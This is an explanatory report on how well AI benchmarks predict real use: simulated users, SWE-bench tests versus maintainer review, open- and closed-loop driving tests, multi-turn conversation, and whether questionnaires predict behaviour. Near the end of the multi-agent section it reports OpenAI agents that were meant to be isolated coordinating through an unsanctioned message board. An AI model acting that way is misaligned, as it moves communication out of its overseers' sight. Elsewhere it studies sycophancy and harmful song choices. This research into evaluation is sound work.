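A fast, repeatable test can also detect a change in a model. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.8 did so much worse than Opus 4.7 that his team suspected a fault in the benchmark. They then found that Anthropic had reported removing a part of the model's training meant to develop business skills. This does not prove that the removal caused the drop, but it suggests that the simulation detected a real difference between the models.

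Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators valuable for broad comparisons between models. This is reasonable, but neither study of simulated customers tested it directly, because each used only one agent with people. An easy simulator can change the ranking if the agents differ in a skill it doesn't require. Suppose agent A never asks for missing details and agent B does. A might succeed 78% of the time and B 76% when customers volunteer everything, but A might drop to 55% and B only to 70% when customers leave things out.

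Trying several simulators shows whether a result depends on one of them, but not whether it holds for people, because most simulators share the same habits. To check this, Zhou and colleagues recommend running all the agents with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. The smaller set should cover every domain and include both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank in the same order, the simulation is adequate for choosing between them. Developers who use human conversations to improve a simulator should check it against different people and tasks.

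Real use can also show what to add to a simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a newer version that builds on lessons from real vending machines and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. There will always be more to add. For example, at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs later opened under AI management, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to the company's account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

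Andon Labs now also copies the full history of a real business up to a chosen moment and continues from there in simulation. The team started doing this after a radio station run by Gemini played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen, so the team replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. According to Petersson, Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. With only 25 trials, a model that never played the song could still have a true rate of up to about 11%. The method lets testers repeat a real situation, but they still need a simulator to generate what the listeners do next.

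## Do automated graders agree with the people who must accept the work?

In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a written problem and returns a code change, so there is no simulated customer. But automated tests replace the maintainer who would normally decide whether to accept that change.

### How SWE-bench scores a change

The benchmark's tests come from the pull request that originally fixed the issue. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and it often includes new or edited tests. OpenAI notes that developers write these tests to check one specific change, so they are not well suited to judging other solutions to the same problem.

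The tests don't cover readability or most project standards. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Django that passed every test but broke the project's rule on how to check true-or-false values.

Automated graders can also miss damage elsewhere in the code. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix modified. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the changes that had passed now failed. They also used a language model to write tests to expose differences between a model's change and the human one, and found different behaviour in 29.6% of cases. Different behaviour is not necessarily wrong, but of 77 such changes they inspected, 28.6% were certainly incorrect. They estimate that weak testing raised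 the scores of the three tools they studied by about six points.

Even a project's full tests can miss a serious fault. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early fix for duplicate database results in Django. The fix passed all the tests and the project accepted it, but developers later withdrew it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years. When the researchers gave it to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used the method that had failed before, and SWE-bench marked its fix correct. The maintainers had also accepted that method at first, so their approval is not a perfect standard either.

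### A blind review by maintainers

To find out how much these omissions matter in combination, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

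The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, the site where they normally work, and either accepted it or requested revisions and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the change. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any, which made the review easier to pass than a real one. METR assumed maintainers would reject any change that failed the benchmark's tests.

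A raw acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because maintainers disagree and may be stricter on some days than others. METR therefore also submitted 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over final details that reviewers disagree about. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found similar inconsistency in ratings of 52 test-passing fixes, partly because raters made up their own criteria.

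METR uses the 68% as a baseline:

adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's changes for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjustment assumes that reviewers would also reject about a third of good AI changes.

After this correction, the models' benchmark scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

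The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. A baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. The correction also accounts only for reviewers rejecting good work. If they sometimes accept bad work by mistake, the true gap is larger.

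Reviewers' fussiness about details does not seem to explain the gap. METR found very similar results when it counted a change as a success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

### Why maintainers said no

Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the issue. More thorough tests could catch many of these functional faults, but would do little to detect unreadable code.

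Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes differed between models, which a benchmark score would not show. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing changes were badly written, so maintainers accepted few more of them. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models with similar test results.

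METR also estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person:

| | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

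Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. The figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate, so the differences between 2, 4 and 6 minutes may mean little. GPT-5's drop is more believable because the maintainers' stated reasons support it.

METR's finding about progress over time is weaker, and it is unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a much wider interval. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

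The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its figure may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

### Would another attempt help?

Each model had a single attempt with no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. It therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

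An earlier, smaller study suggests that some rejected work was fairly close to acceptable. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so a rejected change might still save time, although a developer would also have to read and understand it. The tasks were larger than those in the later study, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17.

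Newer benchmarks have tested whether clearer instructions are enough. Dang and colleagues turned the written rules of SWE-bench Verified's twelve projects into 823 automatic checks. They told agents where to find the rules and asked them to look before starting. Agents using four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna from July 2026, looked for the rules in only 28.9% of runs and broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Putting the rules in a file on the agent's own machine raised compliance by only about nine points. Maintainers would not necessarily reject 43% of the work, because some rules are minor, such as a 71-character limit on the first line of a description.

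In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a specific requirement along with each problem, such as keeping a function compatible with older code. They based the requirements on comments from real code reviews and wrote a separate test for each. Of 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34%) broke the requirement. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because the researchers chose problems with an obvious fix that would break the requirement. But the result shows that telling a model about a standard does not ensure that it will comply.

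Neither benchmark lets the model revise its work in response to a reviewer's objections, and neither includes a maintainer's verdict. Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models from 2026, which are much stronger than Sonnet 4.5, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

Records from real projects offer some indirect evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. Someone other than the submitter approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Projects merged about 95% of the approved requests from each group. The agents may have worked on different kinds of problems than the people did, so this is not a clean comparison of quality.

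Merging is also an imperfect measure of what an agent can do alone. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests by agents and found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit help from a reviewer, who gave feedback or edited the code. According to the study, some rejections result from how a project organises its work and have little to do with the code.

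### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict and reject valid work. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where this had happened. That supports METR's assumption that failing changes are rightly rejected, but the sample was small and not random, and the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%.

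OpenAI found far more faulty tests when it examined the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed. In one task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer had fixed three issues at once. The tests check all three fixes, but the model receives a description of only one issue, so it can do exactly what the description asks and still fail.

SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended for a few months, was supposed to be harder and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark).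 Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and by their labels 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Because both reviews covered only flagged tasks, they would have missed any faults that the filter overlooked.

The audit found four main kinds of fault:

| Fault | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the instructions never mention | Correct work fails |
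| Instructions leave out a requirement that the tests check | Correct work fails |
| Instructions point towards the wrong behaviour | Correct work fails |
| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |

The engineers chose the last fault as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above about 73%, even using the lower count of broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of these tasks. Tests that check too little could explain some of those passes. A model might also produce an unstated detail by chance, or because its training data contained the original fix.

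### What the errors do to scores and rankings

Suppose a model's work is correct on a share p of tasks. If the tests wrongly accept a share a of its incorrect work and wrongly reject a share r of its correct work, then

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, estimated both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, it took 30 random tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the results were correct. By that standard, the tests accepted 8.5% of incorrect work and rejected 24% of correct work. The sample was small, the judge was another automated grader, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, but the figures are useful for illustration:

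| Work that is really correct | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 80% | 62.5% |

Lenient tests raise weak models' scores most, because weak models produce more incorrect work for the tests to accept, while strict tests lower strong models' scores most by rejecting correct work. The two errors cancel out when about 26% of a model's work is correct, so the same benchmark can slightly overrate a weak model and greatly underrate a strong one. Even when the error rates are the same for every model, a real ten-point lead shrinks to less than seven points and is harder to distinguish from chance.

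Extra strictness towards one system can reverse a ranking, just as extra leniency can. Suppose two models produce correct work 70% and 65% of the time, and no incorrect work passes. If the tests reject 24% of the first model's correct work but only 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second's function names more often match those the tests expect, the worse model scores higher, with 58.5% against 53%.

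Lenient tests have affected a real leaderboard. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes, then added tests to catch those that passed the existing ones. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the changes from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved up to first. The original top four were within two points of one another, so fairly small differences in how often each benefited from weak tests were enough to change their order.

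### Putting maintainers' standards into the grader

Stricter tests still cannot measure readability. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, cites METR's results as a reason for building a benchmark around maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks on which maintainers spent more than 40 hours each. The maintainers specified which faults would stop them from merging a change, and any one of these faults scores zero. Tests check whether the code works, and a language model adapts them if a valid solution uses different names. Another language model grades style and design. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the problem.

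In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A change with no serious faults can still lose points for minor ones, so these scores are not acceptance rates.

One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere the program issues one. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text, but Opus scored zero because the maintainer wanted the new function used throughout, in case it is later changed to send warnings somewhere else. That score is reasonable for predicting whether this maintainer would merge the change, but it is a poor measure of whether the program works today.

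Lu and colleagues report that their grader wrongly accepts work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro's. They do not report a blind review like METR's, in which maintainers who had not written the grading rules judged the same changes as the grader. Such a review would show whether their grader predicts what maintainers in general would accept or mainly reproduces the preferences of each task's author.

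## What does a one-step test miss when actions have consequences?

A test that scores one output at a time misses how that output affects the system's later inputs. A grader can judge a code change in isolation because the model has already finished working. But a self-driving car keeps driving, and every turn of the wheel changes what its cameras record next. Replies in a conversation also influence what the user writes, and they stay in the record that the model reads before its next answer.

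### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop testing, a system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. For example, a tester shows a driving system a moment from a human driver's recorded trip, and the system plans a path for the next few seconds. The displacement error is the average distance between that path and the one the human took. The next test item is another recorded moment, regardless of what the system planned.

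In closed-loop testing, the system's steering determines where it is when it plans its next move. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it must plan from there.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that closed-loop tests on real roads are expensive, risky and impossible to repeat exactly. Developers therefore often use simulators, but these can look unrealistic and must run their steps in order. Open-loop tests use real footage and can run in parallel, but the human driver stayed on course, so the footage contains few of the situations that follow a mistake.

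### How errors build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how much this can matter for systems that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a system takes a wrong action with probability e at each step when it is in situations like those the expert met. An open-loop test starts every step from the expert's position, so the expected number of wrong actions in a task of T steps is eT.

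In a closed loop, the first mistake may take the system somewhere the expert never went, and it may then go wrong at every step until the end. A mistake at step t can spoil that step and the T − t steps that remain. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most e, so the expected cost is at most

e[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2

The closed-loop maximum grows roughly with the square of the task's length. If e is 0.001 and T is 100, the expected number of wrong actions is 0.1 in the open-loop case and could be as high as 5.05 in the closed-loop case. Doubling T raises the open-loop number to 0.2 and the closed-loop maximum to 20.1.

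The calculation describes a worst case in which the system never recovers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by Foster, Block and Misra (2024) notes that such cases exist, even in a world with only three possible situations. But a driver who drifts can usually steer back. Foster and colleagues use μ for the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The total loss is then at most μeT, where e is now the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into and T is the task's length. If μ is small, the loss grows only in proportion to T. An open-loop test measures neither μ nor this error rate.

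Foster and colleagues later proved that a suitable training method can reduce the growth in errors to linear without closed-loop practice, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the system uses one rule throughout the task. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the system did not fall further behind the expert as tasks got longer. However, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors can grow exponentially in continuous control, such as steering. Errors tend to be milder when a system chooses from a fixed set of actions.

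### A hundred steps in a row

If a task requires all of its T steps to succeed, and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^T. A system that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes 36.6% of 100-step tasks, and one that gets 98% right completes 13.3%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Improving from 98% to 99% per step doubles the length of task that a system completes half the time, from about 34 steps to 69.

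The formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. Suppose the 98% system corrects three-quarters of its errors, while the 99% system corrects none. Only 0.5% of the first system's steps then leave an uncorrected error, and it completes 60.6% of tasks. The one-step test ranks the two systems in the wrong order because it does not measure the ability to correct errors.

A mistake at one step may also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect at the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not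 have this problem, so the effect depends heavily on the kind of model.

### What open-loop driving scores predict

Researchers have known for years that displacement error is a poor guide to how well a model drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that two models with identical errors could drive very differently, although better test data and measures predicted driving more accurately. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a model could reach top open-loop scores on a popular dataset using little more than the vehicle's own status, such as its speed. That dataset over-represents simple scenes such as straight driving, where carrying on as before is often close to what the human did.

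Newer open-loop tests score what would happen if the car followed the planned path. The first version of the benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) moves a simulated car along the path for four seconds and calculates

score = N × D × (5S + 5P + 2C)/12

N penalises causing a collision and D penalises leaving the road, and either penalty can reduce the whole score to zero. S rewards keeping a safe margin from collisions, P rewards progress and C rewards comfort.

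Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores for eight systems with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in a simulator. The rank correlation was 0.90, with 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order. With only eight systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. In a separate set of seven systems, displacement error had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving performance.

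The NAVSIM scores were much less informative about how high a system would score in the closed loop. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 scored 91.6 and 92.0 in the open-loop test but 66.8 and 89.2 in the closed-loop one. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's low closed-loop score to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because the version of the closed-loop score they used reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive scored higher on progress than two systems that ranked below it in the open loop but above it in the closed loop.

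Wang and colleagues also cite work by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures well among models of the same design but not across designs. An open-loop score is therefore more reliable for a developer comparing two sizes of the same model than for a buyer comparing rival systems.

### Pseudo-simulation

Cao and colleagues developed a cheaper approximation to closed-loop testing, which they call pseudo-simulation. It works in two stages:

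1. The system plans four seconds of driving from a real recorded scene. A program simulates the drive, scores it and notes where the car ends up.
2. The system plans again from several artificial camera views, which the testers have already generated for positions around the point the human driver reached. Each of these plans gets its own score.

The second stage gives the most weight to the views nearest to where the system's first plan ended. A view at distance d from that point gets a weight proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), with σ² set to 0.1. A system that drifts to the left is therefore tested mainly on whether it can recover from being too far left. The final score is the first stage's score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores.

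The researchers tested pseudo-simulation on 83 driving systems and compared the results with eight-second closed-loop simulations. Displacement error had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores. A single-stage test that scored the consequences of the plan reached a correlation of 0.83, and adding the second stage, which tested recovery, raised it to 0.89. Most of the improvement over displacement error therefore came from scoring consequences. Pseudo-simulation ran each system about 13 times per scene, compared with 80 for closed-loop simulation, but preparing the artificial views took one to two hours per scene.

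Pseudo-simulation scores were usually lower than closed-loop scores, because the test puts cars into difficult positions that they might not have reached by themselves.

In one experiment, an established driving system scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images of the same scenes, so the use of artificial images had little effect by itself. Its score fell to 44.2 on artificial images from positions off the human driver's path. Its ability to recognise roads and vehicles barely changed between the two artificial sets, which suggests that the score fell because the system planned worse from unfamiliar positions.

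Eight seconds is a short drive, and an open-loop score would probably predict a whole journey less well. The NAVSIM researchers found that their open-loop score matched closed-loop results better when they shortened the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to four. These studies also ran their closed-loop tests in simulators. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict driving on real roads, and *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the link between offline scores and driving on real roads as still unclear. But simulators are becoming more realistic. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one, AlpaSim, that generates photorealistic camera images in a closed loop.

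### Splitting an instruction across a conversation

Most language-model benchmarks give the model everything it needs in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 benchmark instructions into pieces. In one school maths problem, a child makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it takes to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until the child is ready for the snowball fight. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one more piece per message.

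The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task. Results for GPT-4.1 on four of them show the pattern:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Database queries | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| Commands to other software | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| School mathematics | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |

Across all models and tasks, scores averaged 39% lower when the instructions were split across several messages than when they were complete. Scores were only about 5% lower when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The split conversations even had a scoring advantage, because a model could try again after a wrong answer.

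Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it. In a further test, the earlier conversation lowered GPT-4o's score even when the model had all the information it needed. It scored 90.9% when all the pieces arrived in a single message, but 76.6% when they were spread over several messages and then repeated together in the last one. In the second case, the conversation also contained the model's own earlier answers.

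The models also became much less consistent. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues measured the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores over ten runs. With split instructions, this gap averaged about 50 points, more than double the gap with complete instructions. The 90th percentile score fell by only 16%, however, so someone who tried a conversation once and got a good answer could easily miss the problem.

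Splitting the instructions changed the models' scores much more than their overall ranking. On the five tasks that all 15 models attempted, the rank correlation between average scores with complete and split instructions is about 0.90. Among the ten models that did best with complete instructions, it is only about 0.66. Scores with complete instructions could be even more misleading on individual tasks. When the task was writing commands to other software, splitting the instructions lowered Command A's score from 98.5% to 72.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 95.4% to 33.3%.

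The simulated user only supplied the missing details. Real users may change their minds, which would make the task harder, but they may also notice a wrong answer and explain the mistake. The 39% is therefore a rough guide to results with real users.

When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Training can help much more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training models to wait to answer while information is still arriving, and then to answer as they would have answered the complete instruction. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions. The weakness seems to be largely learned behaviour that developers can train away.

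### Damage that stays in a document

Consequences can also build up outside the conversation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on repeated edits to documents from 52 fields of work. Each edit had an inverse. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one in date order. If both edits were perfect, the final document would match the original. The researchers chained ten such pairs and measured how much of the original survived. Each edit took place in a new session, so only the document carried over.

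| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |

Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between performance after two edits and performance after 20 is about 0.97. The paper's introduction nevertheless calls the first "not predictive" of the second, which is true of some pairs of models, such as Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. A two-edit test would be a good way to choose between most of these models, but it would be a very poor basis for deciding whether to let one edit a document unsupervised.

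Compounding the early losses would not have given the right final level either. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the document in every pair of edits, only 56% would have survived all ten pairs, but 71.5% did, perhaps because the parts that are easiest to damage are damaged first. For Python code, most models kept at least 98% after 20 edits. Nobody checked the documents between edits, so a careful user could prevent some of the damage, although the errors were often hard to notice.

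OpenAI found that simulating extra turns did not improve its forecasts of how models behave after release, so a longer test is not necessarily better.

### Interaction among agents

Open-loop driving tests usually replay the recorded movements of other cars, so those cars cannot react to the system under test. In the NAVSIM study, open-loop scores predicted closed-loop results about as well when the other cars in the closed-loop tests could react as when they could not. But those cars followed simple rules. AI agents can influence one another in many more ways, such as by sharing information or dividing up work, and tests that run one agent at a time miss these effects.

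*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's summary, although each was supposed to be isolated in its own test environment.

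## Does a model behave in a test as it does in use?

Tests of coding, driving or medical advice measure how well a system can do something. Developers also want to know a model's tendencies, meaning what it usually does when it has several options, such as whether it gives in to users who are wrong. The two cheap ways to find out are to ask the model what it is like or what it would do, and to stage a situation and watch what it does.

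### Asking the model

Psychologists use questionnaires because people's answers predict what they do, although often weakly. The best-known questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In people, the correlation between one of these traits and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire and a self-control questionnaire with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology experiments. To measure risk-taking, the researchers had each model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over when some cards carried penalties. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing view, and recorded whether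 it changed its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant, so the models' answers may carry some information about their behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that studies of people would suggest, close to the 50% expected by chance. A tester who assumed the human pattern would therefore get the direction wrong about half the time. Only one model, Qwen3-235B, matched the human directions clearly more often than chance (82%).

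The researchers also instructed the models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to users changed little and inconsistently.

Han and colleagues changed the prompt and other settings and looked at whether each model's actions varied with its answers. A buyer instead needs to know whether the models that give worse answers also behave worse. Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested this on 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). They gave the models a standard sexism questionnaire, with items such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", and analysed the wording of reference letters the models wrote for men and women. They also compared the models' answers to a racism questionnaire with the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and Black users whose profiles were otherwise identical.

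Models with better questionnaire scores were not less biased in their behaviour. If anything they were more biased, since the correlations for sexism and racism ranged from weakly to strongly negative. With only 17 models, a correlation of up to about 0.48 in either direction could be due to chance, so the weaker results may mean that there is no relationship. A plausible explanation for the mismatch is that developers train models to reject openly offensive statements, but this training does not reach subtler habits such as the choice of adjectives in a woman's reference letter. Many questionnaire answers also changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

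### Trick questions about bias

Other short tests do not ask the model to describe itself, but can still be very unlike anything a user would request. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) calls these "trick tests". In one, the model reads that a physician hired a secretary because "he" (or "she") was overwhelmed with clients, and has to work out who the pronoun refers to. A biased model answers correctly more often when the answer fits the stereotype.

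Lum and colleagues compared three such tests with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, inventing typical users for a product, and writing exercises for people learning English. They used the same measures of bias for both. One of them, for example, is

(1/n) Σ |pₘ − p_f|

where n is the number of occupations, and pₘ and p_f are the shares of texts about each occupation in which the main character is male or female. A score of 0 means an even split for every occupation.

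The study covered only seven models, all of them old, from two families. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three trick tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and measure, whereas a size picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. Just as importantly, results differed between the realistic tasks, so a test based on bedtime stories would not have shown which model wrote the least biased language exercises.

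### When answers do predict actions

The size of the gap between words and actions can depend on how researchers score it. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic. The models then chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one opposing it. Scores for agreement between the models' stated values and their choices ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect.

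GPT-4o-mini's choice contradicted its stated view in only 15.5% of cases, even though those scores look very poor. They are F1 scores, which focus on one of two categories, and Shen and colleagues coded disagreement with a value as that category. As normally calculated, F1 therefore leaves out cases where a model endorses a value and then picks the matching action, which were probably most of the cases. The "actions" were also options in a multiple-choice question, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that two kinds of written answer match.

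Questions about a specific act predict a model's behaviour better than questions about its character, at least under favourable conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, repeated much of the earlier experiment with 11 models, but added questions about the task itself. For example, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game, as well as whether it was cautious in general. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty was 0.40, similar to results for people. The Big Five answers still predicted almost nothing.

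On a fourth task, which measured stereotyped associations, the correlation was −0.59. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to make more stereotyped associations. The direction also varied between models. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tester therefore could not simply reverse the questionnaire's results. They would have to check the questionnaire against behaviour for each model, so it would save much less work.

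Users do not normally give a model a questionnaire before asking for help, so a fairer test puts the questions and the task in separate conversations. When this was done, the answers still predicted stereotyping and honesty but no longer predicted sycophancy. Part of the agreement seen within a single conversation arose because models that had just evaluated a policy tended to adopt it. Sycophancy also varied between conversations, and no questionnaire can predict a behaviour that varies in this way with the immediate context.

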